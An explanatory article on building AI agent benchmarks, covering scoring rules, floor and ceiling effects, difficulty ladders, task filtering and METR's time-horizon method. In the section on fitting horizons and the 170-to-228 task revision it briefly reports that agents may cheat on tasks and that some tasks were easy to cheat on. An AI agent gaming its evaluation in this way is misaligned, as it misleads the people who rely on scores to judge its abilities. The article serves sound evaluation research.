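# Difficulty Ladders and Partial-Credit Scoring in AI Agent Benchmarks

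## What a benchmark score records, and how it reaches a floor or a ceiling

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, edit files or operate a website. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders use them to track how fast capabilities grow. Scores are useful for these purposes only while better agents score higher than worse ones, and on many benchmarks that stops being true within a few years. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 2,294 software repair tasks, of which the best model tested solved 1.96%. By 2026, the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified, a curated subset of 500 tasks, all solved between 76% and 80%. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found no significant difference between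 any two of those agents.

The two main ways to delay this are to include tasks of widely different difficulty and to give each attempt a graded score instead of a pass or a fail.

### From a bug report to a score

A SWE-bench task begins with a bug report or feature request from GitHub. The agent receives this text (195 words on average) and the project's code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average). An *agent* is a model plus its *scaffold*, the software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that scaffolds strongly affect both accuracy and cost, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

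The agent looks for the faulty code, edits it and submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. Each attempt is called a *run*. Model output varies, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

The evaluation software then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human developer's fix. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A run succeeds only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks with a successful run.

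A *verifier* is a check applied to a run, here the test suite. The *scoring rule* turns verifier results into the run's score. The *reference solution* is a known good answer, here the developer's patch. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends writing one for every task because it proves that the task is solvable and that the verifiers accept a correct answer. The *baseline* is the result of doing nothing useful, here the untouched code.

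The score leaves out much of what happens between the baseline and the reference. Jimenez and colleagues sort patches into six outcomes. A patch may fix the issue cleanly, fix it but break something else, fix part of it, fix part of it and break something else, have no effect that the tests detect, or leave the issue in place and break something else. The clean fix scores one and the other five score zero. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, a 2026 paper, describes this rule as the current official protocol. The rule is a reasonable test of whether a patch is usable, since a maintainer would not merge one that breaks the project, but it does not measure how close the agent came to a clean fix.

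### Three scoring rules

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gathers results from 30 agent benchmarks and sorts their scoring rules into three types. In its notation, a run gets verifier results r₁ to r_N and a score S of 0 or 1.

*Direct* scoring uses the verdict of a single verifier as the score (S = r₁) and discards the verifier's intermediate results. *Messier* lists SWE-bench under direct scoring because its test script returns one verdict, even though the script contains dozens of tests.

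*All-pass* scoring requires every check to pass: S = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N. A run that fails one check scores zero, just like a run that fails them all. With many checks the rule becomes very strict. If an agent passes each of 100 independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all of them in 0.6% of runs; at 99% per check, it does so in 37%. Real checks are not independent, but the effect still appears in practice. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, applies between 23 and 194 checks to each task. When Krsteski and colleagues re-scored its runs, 0.17% succeeded under the all-pass rule, while the average run passed 29% of its checks. The two scoring methods ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.975. However, the comparison covers only five agents, which may differ so much in performance that almost any rule would rank them the same way.

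*Threshold* scoring computes a summary g of the verifier results, such as their mean, and compares it with a threshold γ: S = 1 if g(r₁, …, r_N) ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't record how far g is above or below γ. In query-optimize, a task from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes and compares the time with a limit, but, as Dong and colleagues point out, it then discards the measurement. They found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a threshold in this way.

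### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A benchmark has a *floor effect* when agents of different ability all score near the bottom, so their scores don't distinguish them. SWE-bench was close to a floor effect in 2023, when ChatGPT-3.5 solved about 0.2% of the tasks and Claude 2, the best model tested, solved about 2%. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top. The ceiling can be below 100% because some tasks may be impossible to pass as written.

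A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer separates the best agents. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the word more narrowly. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically alike and close to its ceiling, and *stagnated* if the models are alike but not close to the ceiling. In practice they take the best observed score as the ceiling, which blurs the distinction. They compared the first- and fifth-ranked models on 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. That count depends on their error formula, which replaces the number of test items with its square root, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. This makes ties more common. When they used the full number instead, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although their ranking by saturation changed little.

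Saturation has two different causes. Sometimes the tasks have become too easy, and the leading agents do all of them with no room for improvement. Akhtar and colleagues consider this a good outcome if the benchmark measured the right thing. In other cases, the agents still differ in what they produce, but the score doesn't show it. The score may be too coarse, because one pass or fail per task, over a few hundred tasks, is too little data to detect a gap of a point or less. The score may also be capped, so that an agent that makes the slow query ten times faster than the limit requires gets the same 1 as an agent that barely meets it.

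Scoring the same runs again in more detail can show whether the tasks or the scoring caused the floor or ceiling. If the new scores separate the agents, the tasks were still informative and the original score was too coarse. Dong and colleagues rescored released runs from eight benchmarks and concluded that much of the saturation came from the scoring.

### How much a pass/fail task can tell

A simple model of success shows why both ends of the scale are uninformative. Let θ be an agent's ability and β a task's difficulty, and let the chance of passing be

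P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

This is the Rasch model, the simplest of the *item response models*, which place agents and tasks on one scale. The unit of the scale is the logit. An agent one logit stronger than another has about 2.7 times the odds of success on every task. When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of passing is 50%.

Suppose that agent A is one logit stronger than agent B, and that each attempts the same 100 equally hard tasks once. If p_A and p_B are their chances of passing, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

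√( p_A(1 − p_A)/100 + p_B(1 − p_B)/100 ).

The table gives the expected result for tasks at three levels of difficulty, measured from the point midway between the two agents.

| Difficulty of the 100 tasks | A passes | B passes | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 logits below the midpoint | 98.9% | 97.1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| At the midpoint | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
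| 4 logits above the midpoint | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. On tasks at the midpoint, it produces a gap of about three and a half standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. On the easy tasks, the gap is smaller than its standard error. Because nearly every run on those tasks ends the same way, the standard error falls to a bit under a third of its midpoint value, but the gap falls to about a thirteenth. A tester with only the easy tasks would need about 1,500 of them to separate A from B as clearly as 100 midpoint tasks do. Anthropic warns developers that near saturation, a large improvement in capability can look like a small improvement in score.

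Statisticians express this with Fisher information, a measure of how much one result narrows down an agent's ability. For a pass/fail task, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out, it is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P),

where a, the task's discrimination, is the steepness with which success rises with ability (1 in the Rasch model). With a = 1 the information is 0.25 at a 50% chance of passing, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The formula gives the same value for P and for 1 − P, so a task that agents almost never pass is as uninformative as one they almost always pass. In practice the floor is the better place to be. Agents improve, and a task that is too hard this year may be informative next year, whereas a task that every leading agent passes will not become useful for ranking their successors.

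All this assumes that a strong enough agent would pass. But a faulty task's success rate stays at zero however able the agent is, so from the outside it looks exactly like a very hard task. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1 of their benchmark with repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Some had relied on outside software that had since changed, and others gave agents too few computing resources. In query-optimize, the instructions specified one dialect of the SQL database language, but the tests checked for another. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. Anthropic advises suspecting the task first when a frontier model fails it on every one of many runs.

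### Two remedies

A *difficulty ladder* is a set of tasks spread from easy to hard, so that an agent of almost any ability meets some tasks that it passes about half the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) confirms on real test items that information is highest where difficulty is close to the model's ability. Most of the ladder is therefore uninformative about any one agent. If the 100 tasks in the example were spaced evenly over eight logits, with A and B in the middle, the expected gap would be about 2.5 standard errors instead of 3.6. If A and B were instead centred on the hardest task, the gap would still be about 1.8 standard errors, double what it is with 100 tasks that are all four logits too easy. A ladder thus repairs floors and ceilings within its range, but it cannot recover information that a scoring rule discards within a task, and it needs harder tasks as agents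 improve. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. As a result, the newsletter Understanding AI noted, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks, ran from 5 hours to 66.

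*Graded scores* address that loss directly. At the floor, they give partial credit for incomplete solutions. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), for example, divides jobs of up to several hours into intermediate targets and grades progress through them. At the ceiling, they can give credit for beating the reference solution. Both uses need something to measure, and about 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, which can't detect a partial fix. Counting the pass-to-pass tests as well would make matters worse, because a patch that does nothing already passes 51 of 52 tests (98%) on a typical task. Graded scores therefore usually set that baseline to zero. They also inherit every mistake in the verifiers. When a task has one correct end state and all the leading agents reach it, their results are identical, and only a harder task will separate them.

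## Building a ladder of task difficulty

Before spreading tasks from easy to hard, a designer needs to assign each one a difficulty. This can be based on the time or training people need to do the task, how the task is constructed, a prediction from its text, or the results of agents that have already tried it.

### Human working time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Readers who have never seen the benchmark can understand an hour of expert work. The measure also doesn't depend on which agents exist, so it can rank tasks that no agent can do yet.

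METR's testers are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they work with the same tools as the agents, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*. They earned extra for speed or success, as emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks* reports, and they failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

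t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n).

If three people take one, two and eight hours to finish a task, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7. The geometric mean treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as errors of the same size, which suits times that range from one second to more than twenty hours. When nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

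These times are noisy. METR measured the noise in single attempts on tasks that several people had completed, and the noise in estimates on tasks that had both an estimate and a timed success. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the true length. About 80% of estimates fell within a factor of 4, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty-two. Averaging several attempts reduces the noise. Under METR's noise model, the geometric mean of four attempts is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

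METR reports that people had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite under timed conditions. The smaller suite before it had 6 such completed tasks, so the number with human times fell even though METR had added more tasks of this length. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

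Noise also biases the longest estimates upward, because some of them belong to shorter tasks whose estimates came out too high. METR concludes that it probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, which makes the best agents look more able than they are. As a rough test, it reduced every length above eight hours to eight. This lowered the time horizons of recent models, the task length at which they should succeed half the time, by 10–15%.

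Leaving out failed human attempts creates a bias in the other direction. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them more than six hours, but METR excludes such attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included them and found that time horizons rose by 28–47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Errors of this size are tolerable when a ladder compares a ten-minute task with a ten-hour one, but they can easily reverse the order of a four-hour task and an eight-hour one.

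Even perfectly measured human completion times would not match how hard tasks are for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to fit a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take humans 3, 10 and 30 minutes are therefore almost equally hard for AI, while 5-hour tasks are clearly harder than 30-minute ones.

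### Contest times and levels of expertise

Security contests already record human solve times. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams race to break into a system and find a secret string. The *first-solve time* is how long the fastest team took. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, used first-solve times to order 40 tasks from four contests, with times ranging from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best agents of that year, working without hints, solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. First-solve times come from motivated experts in competition, but each is the minimum over many teams, so it depends on how many teams entered and which task each team tried first. This also means first-solve times are not comparable with METR's averages.

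Other benchmarks sort tasks by the expertise they require rather than the time they take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. The apprentice level corresponds to less than a year of experience and the expert level typically to more than ten. In late 2023, models completed under 9% of apprentice tasks. By 2025, the best models completed half, and the institute tested the first model to complete any expert task. These levels are easy to explain to a minister or a company board, but they are coarse, and they are based on what people must learn, which a model may already have learned.

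Exam questions meant for more advanced candidates aren't always harder for models. *FinExam-10K* (2026) found only a weak association between the stage of a finance exam and how hard its questions were for models, with a Cramér's V of 0.174 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the exams for chartered financial analysts, 25.5% of Level II questions were hard for models, compared with 19.9% of questions from the more advanced Level III.

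Authors can also define tiers by counting features of a task, such as the steps it takes. GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of questions for general assistants, has three levels based roughly on how many steps and tools an answer needs. Such counts are objective but capture only part of difficulty. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), judges compared pairs of finance tasks and chose the harder one in each. The number of criteria in a task's grading rubric explained only about half of the variation in the resulting ranking. Depth of reasoning matched the judges' choices much more closely. In 88% of the pairs where they saw a difference in depth, they also judged the task that required deeper reasoning to be harder overall.

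*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) mixes several principles. Its tasks are professional projects that experts had already completed, and the public ones fall into three tiers. The table gives the results for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall pass rate. The score is the average credit per task, including partial credit.

| Tier | Tasks | What puts a task there | Full passes | Mean score |
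|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Current agents can partly complete it | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | Together the tasks cover all 55 fields of work | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | Most agents never pass it | 0.0% | 11.2 |

Every configuration in the main results had a lower mean score on each successive tier. This is weak evidence of a good ladder for the top and bottom tiers, because current agents' performance helped define them. The middle tier is a sample of fields, and nothing in its definition makes it harder than the first. Some tasks also belong to more than one tier, so the tier sizes add up to 160 although there are only 152 tasks. Sun and colleagues intend the tiers mainly for choosing a subset that fits a budget, since one run costs $3–10 on average, and the tiers serve that purpose well. They will become less accurate as a measure of difficulty, because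 a task that agents can partly complete today may be trivial for them in a year.

### Tasks with adjustable difficulty

A designer who generates tasks can set their difficulty directly. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) does this with a planning puzzle in which the agent must complete a partly filled grid, such as a timetable of five days with seven periods each. The designer sets the number of *hidden slots*, the cells the agent has to fill, and the number of *decoys*, wrong candidates that look right for their own cell but break a rule that applies to the whole grid.

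In one example, a cell needs a course with a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. The whole timetable needs at least 85 credits and may cost at most 10,895. Of the cell's 24 wrong candidates, 17 break the cell's own limits, so the agent can discard them at once. The other seven are decoys, which the agent can rule out only by considering the rest of the timetable. The generator accepts a decoy only if the timetable would still break one of its overall limits with the remaining cells filled correctly, so each puzzle has a single solution.

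Yang and colleagues then checked that the settings worked. With no decoys, the number of steps agents took grew roughly in line with the number of hidden slots. With 15 hidden slots, the scores of three models fell as the number of decoys rose from 0 to 25. Across the whole benchmark, 13 open models scored between 0.6% and 84.9%, so the puzzles distinguish between models across a wide range of ability. However, scores also fall as hidden slots increase, so the two settings are less independent than intended, since slots were meant to control length and decoys were meant to control difficulty. Each of the 54 combinations of settings has only six puzzles, one per subject area, so the result for any single combination is very uncertain.

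*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) has a ladder of six tiers, each adding one new demand. All 30 tasks use the same eight simple tools and a small fixed database, so changes in outside software cannot affect the results. The table compares GPT-5 with gemma4:26b, the best of 16 open models overall.

| Tier | New demand | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 100.0% | 80.0% |
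| A | Call one tool | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| B | Feed one tool's output into another | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| C | Choose a path based on a result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| D | Combine sources that conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| E | Plan over many steps under lasting constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% |

The ladder works as intended except at the bottom, where GPT-5 does worse on the easiest tier than on the next two. All of its failures there came from one of the five tasks, an incident summary, which it failed on every run. It had paraphrased the source in technical terms that didn't match the verifier's keywords. Karmakar and Chatterjee don't blame the test software, since much smaller models passed the same task. Those passes show that the task is possible, but the verifier may still reject some good summaries, and this one doubtful task lowered GPT-5's score on the tier by 20 points.

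Generated tasks are easy to produce, and a designer can make new ones whenever models have memorised the old ones, but they don't closely resemble real work. A model that copes well with decoys in a timetable puzzle may still be poor at finding a fault in an unfamiliar program, so a ladder of puzzles measures progress on real work only to the extent that performance on the puzzles correlates with performance on that work.

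### Predicting difficulty before any run

For real tasks, designers would like to know the difficulty before paying for runs. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that running one agent through SWE-bench Verified costs $350–500. They trained a difficulty predictor on public results from four coding benchmarks. They fitted the Rasch model to those results to get a difficulty for every task. A language model rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs, and a second model turned the task's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a linear regression to predict difficulty from the ratings and the embedding. For a new task, the predicted difficulty and an agent's known ability give the agent's chance of passing.

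Ge and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The comparison column uses only average success rates, not the task's content. The upper bound comes from a model that had already been given the results it was predicting.

| What the predictor had not seen | Average success rate only | Predictor | Upper bound |
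|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some tasks in GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The predictor closes 30% to 54% of the gap between the simple average and the upper bound. It works best when agents have already run on other tasks from the same benchmark. It also improves when given more than the task description. On GSO, where agents speed up programs, the language model's ratings gave an AUC of 0.774 with all the materials, 0.728 without the reference solution and 0.710 with the description alone. The designer therefore gets the most useful prediction only after writing the solution and the tests, though still before any agent attempts the task.

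Krsteski and colleagues tried a simpler version on 9,299 tasks from their collection of benchmarks, using embeddings alone. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.508. Always guessing the average difficulty of the task's benchmark gave 0.465, so most of the predictive power came from knowing which benchmark a task belonged to. When they removed differences between benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.298. This correlation is too weak to put tasks on the right rung, but it could help a designer decide which candidates to run first.

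### Keeping only what current agents fail

Many designers now run strong agents on their candidate tasks and discard the tasks that the agents pass too often. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* is a set of 82 tasks chosen in this way from 54 existing benchmarks. The filter ran three models on each task, three times in each of two scaffolds, and kept the task if at most 6 of the 18 runs succeeded. This cut 6,627 candidates to 1,311.

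Many of the 1,311 remaining tasks were faulty, because filtering for tasks that agents fail also selects tasks that nobody can pass. An AI auditor read each task's instructions, tests and runs, and cut the set to 307. Human reviewers then selected 100, and 82 remained after further repairs and removals. The reviewers found that roughly a third of the hardest candidates were broken. On one benchmark, for example, the software never triggered events that the task depended on, so every run timed out. Another had tests that required exact log messages the instructions never mentioned. No agent passed more than 30% of the final set.

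A filter also selects some tasks only because their runs were unlucky. If each of the 18 runs has an even chance of success, a task will have six or fewer successes about 12% of the time. Such a task looks harder during selection than it does afterwards, so a designer should measure the difficulty of the chosen tasks again with fresh runs.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 engineering tasks, each scored on a continuous scale from the starting solution to an estimate of the best attainable result. Cole and colleagues rejected any version of a task on which a frontier agent averaged at least two-thirds of the way up this scale over three tries. The best model in their results, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the low scores. The benchmark measures performance on tasks that were hard for earlier frontier models,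 and performance on ordinary engineering work could be much better.

Filtering can also distort the ranking. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, agents X and Y both pass 25, only X passes another 25, only Y passes another 25, and both fail the rest, so they tie at 50%. If the designer removes every task that X passes, 50 tasks remain, and X scores 0% while Y scores 50%. If the designer instead removes only the tasks that both pass, 75 remain and each agent scores 33%, so the comparison is still fair.

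Cole and colleagues reduce this bias by using four filter models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Any one model's particular weaknesses then have less influence on which tasks survive. But all four come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the filter may still favour models from other companies, and it may favour newer models too. Fable 5.2, which was not used as a filter, scored 25.5 points more than the filter model Fable 5.1. Most of that difference may be real improvement, but how much can't be determined from the benchmark alone.

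Selecting tasks that agents fail is a good way to build the top of a difficulty ladder. Used alone, this method leaves out easier tasks, so weaker agents all score near zero and the benchmark cannot measure the field's progress.

### Spacing the rungs and checking them

A designer can first sort candidate tasks roughly by difficulty, using human completion times or a predictor, and then run a varied group of agents on all of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which selects tasks with success rates between 30% and 70%, needed five to ten agents before its selection became reliable and about fifteen before it was stable. The group should include weak agents, because results from strong ones provide little information about the easier tasks. Fitting the Rasch model to the results then gives each task a difficulty in logits.

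The same band can be used to decide how far apart the rungs should be. An agent has a 30% to 70% chance of passing a task whose difficulty is within 0.85 logits of the agent's ability, so if neighbouring rungs are at most 1.7 logits apart, every agent within the ladder's range has at least one rung in that band. Wider gaps can hide progress. Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks at difficulty 0 and 30 at difficulty 8, and a developer releases four agents, each two logits stronger than the one before. The table compares their expected passes on this benchmark with those on a benchmark that has 20 tasks each at difficulties 0, 4 and 8.

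| Agent's ability (logits) | Passes with rungs at 0 and 8 | Passes with rungs at 0, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 31.2 | 35.4 |
| 7 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| 9 | 51.9 | 54.5 |

On the first benchmark, the second agent passes 2.4 more tasks than the first agent, a gain of about 1.4 standard errors that could easily be due to chance. Two releases later, the same gain in ability adds 13.9 passes. Scores appear to plateau and then leap, although ability rose steadily. With the middle rung added, the gains are 10.9, 9.0 and 10.1 passes, and the first is about 3.4 standard errors. The spacing there is still wider than the rule recommends, but even one rung in the gap makes most of the progress visible.

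The number of tasks per rung depends on how small a difference the benchmark should detect. If a rung's difficulty is midway between two agents' abilities and each agent tries every task once, separating their scores by two standard errors takes about 8 tasks when the agents are two logits apart and about 31 when they are one logit apart. Neighbouring rungs add some information, so each rung needs slightly fewer tasks than this.

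These counts assume tasks that differ from one another. Running the same few tasks many times doesn't help much. On most AgentFloor tiers, GPT-5 made 45 attempts, but they covered only five tasks. On tiers B to D, the 95% intervals for the difference between its score and gemma4:26b's were 31 to 36 points wide. In OWE-Bench, scores varied far more between tasks than between runs of the same task. METR allows for near-duplicates by weighting each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so 16 similar tasks count as much as 4 unrelated ones. Each rung also needs a mix of subjects. If all the long tasks involve machine learning and all the short ones involve looking things up, the ladder can't separate difficulty from subject.

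If every agent fails a task on the top rung, the Rasch model can't give that task a finite difficulty. The designer then has to place it by how long it takes humans or by expert judgment, and show with a reference solution that it can be solved.

The last step is to check that success rates fall with each harder rung. This requires agents that weren't used to set the difficulties, because tasks sorted by one group's failures will always look well ordered for that group. Rungs with few tasks can also appear in the wrong order by chance. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each task on one rung and a 30% chance of solving each task on the next, it will do better on the harder rung about one time in twenty with five tasks per rung, and almost never with twenty.

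If several agents show the same reversal, the designer should look at individual tasks for a faulty verifier or a wrong human estimate. Even when scores fall steadily as difficulty rises, a rung may not be useful for every comparison. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a chemistry simulator, the hardest scenarios were hard for every agent. Scenarios that were easy for the best agents but hard for middling ones separated the two groups.

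## Estimating ability from the length of tasks an agent can do

Once each task has a human completion time, a benchmark can express an agent's ability in hours. METR introduced this measure, the *50% time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. A percentage score depends on the mix of tasks, so adding twenty very hard ones lowers it even though the agent is no worse. The time horizon should hardly change, because the agent was already likely to fail tasks that hard.

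### From runs to a horizon

METR's January 2026 suite of 228 tasks has three parts. SWAA contains 66 short software tasks, the quickest of which take a person about a second. HCAST contains 157 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and many of them take much longer. RE-Bench contains five AI research engineering problems in which the agent tries to improve a measured result.

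An agent usually makes six to eight runs at each task, and a scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then check runs in which the agent may have cheated, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its estimates. The next step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

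p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's human time and log is the natural logarithm. The fit has to find two numbers for each agent. One is h, the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half. The other is β, the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model from the first section with log human time in place of difficulty, plus a slope that can differ between agents. The same formula is easier to read as odds:

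p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

Doubling a task's length halves the odds of success if the slope is 1, and cuts them by about a third if the slope is 0.6.

To find h and β, METR maximises the weighted log-likelihood

Σ wᵢ [Sᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Sᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where Sᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i, pᵢ is the curve's prediction for it, and wᵢ is the weight that reduces the influence of large families of similar tasks. The sum is highest when the curve gives high probabilities to the runs that passed and low ones to the runs that failed. METR fits each agent separately, so adding a new agent does not change the horizons of the old ones.

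The fitted curve also gives the length of task for any other success rate. For 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so (h / t)^β = 4 and the *80% time horizon* is

t = h(1/4)^(1/β).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6 has odds of 12^0.6, or about 4.4 to 1, on a one-hour task, which is an 82% chance of success. On a 30-hour task its chance is 37%. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours, so it meets even this modest standard of reliability only on tasks about a tenth as long as those it completes half the time.

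Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. For 99% success, the formula gives about 20 seconds in this example, but that number depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### What an interval and a horizon mean

METR calculates confidence intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. It recalculates the weights and refits the curve to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the spread of the horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. The interval often extends from half the estimate to twice the estimate. It does not account for errors in the human times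 or a wrong choice of curve.

Drawing whole families matters because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore partly reflected how many tasks of that length it could do at all. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Results were unanimous for 83% of the combinations of system and task, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given a task's length.

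A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so METR suggests comparing the agent with a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner. An agent with this horizon cannot necessarily do any two hours of professional work, because the test tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

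### The move from 170 tasks to 228

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The table gives the horizons of five models on both suites, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 170 tasks (minutes) | 228 tasks (minutes) | Change |
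|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by more than half, although the model had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Horizons are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the suite.

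At the same time, METR switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. These differences are well within the intervals, and METR attributes most of the change in the table to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

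The larger suite measured strong agents more precisely. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times, because the suite had more tasks that the model could fail. This benefit lasted only until agents could do most of those tasks too.

### Agents near the top rung

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the top of the ladder. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

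Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Without enough hard tasks, the fit extrapolates from easier ones, and the result depends heavily on the slope. Suppose the data firmly establish an 82% success rate on one-hour tasks but leave the slope uncertain. The 50% horizon is nearly 20 hours with a slope of 0.5, 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, and 8.4 hours with a slope of 0.7. The 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours in all three cases, because it lies in the range where the agent's success rate is known.

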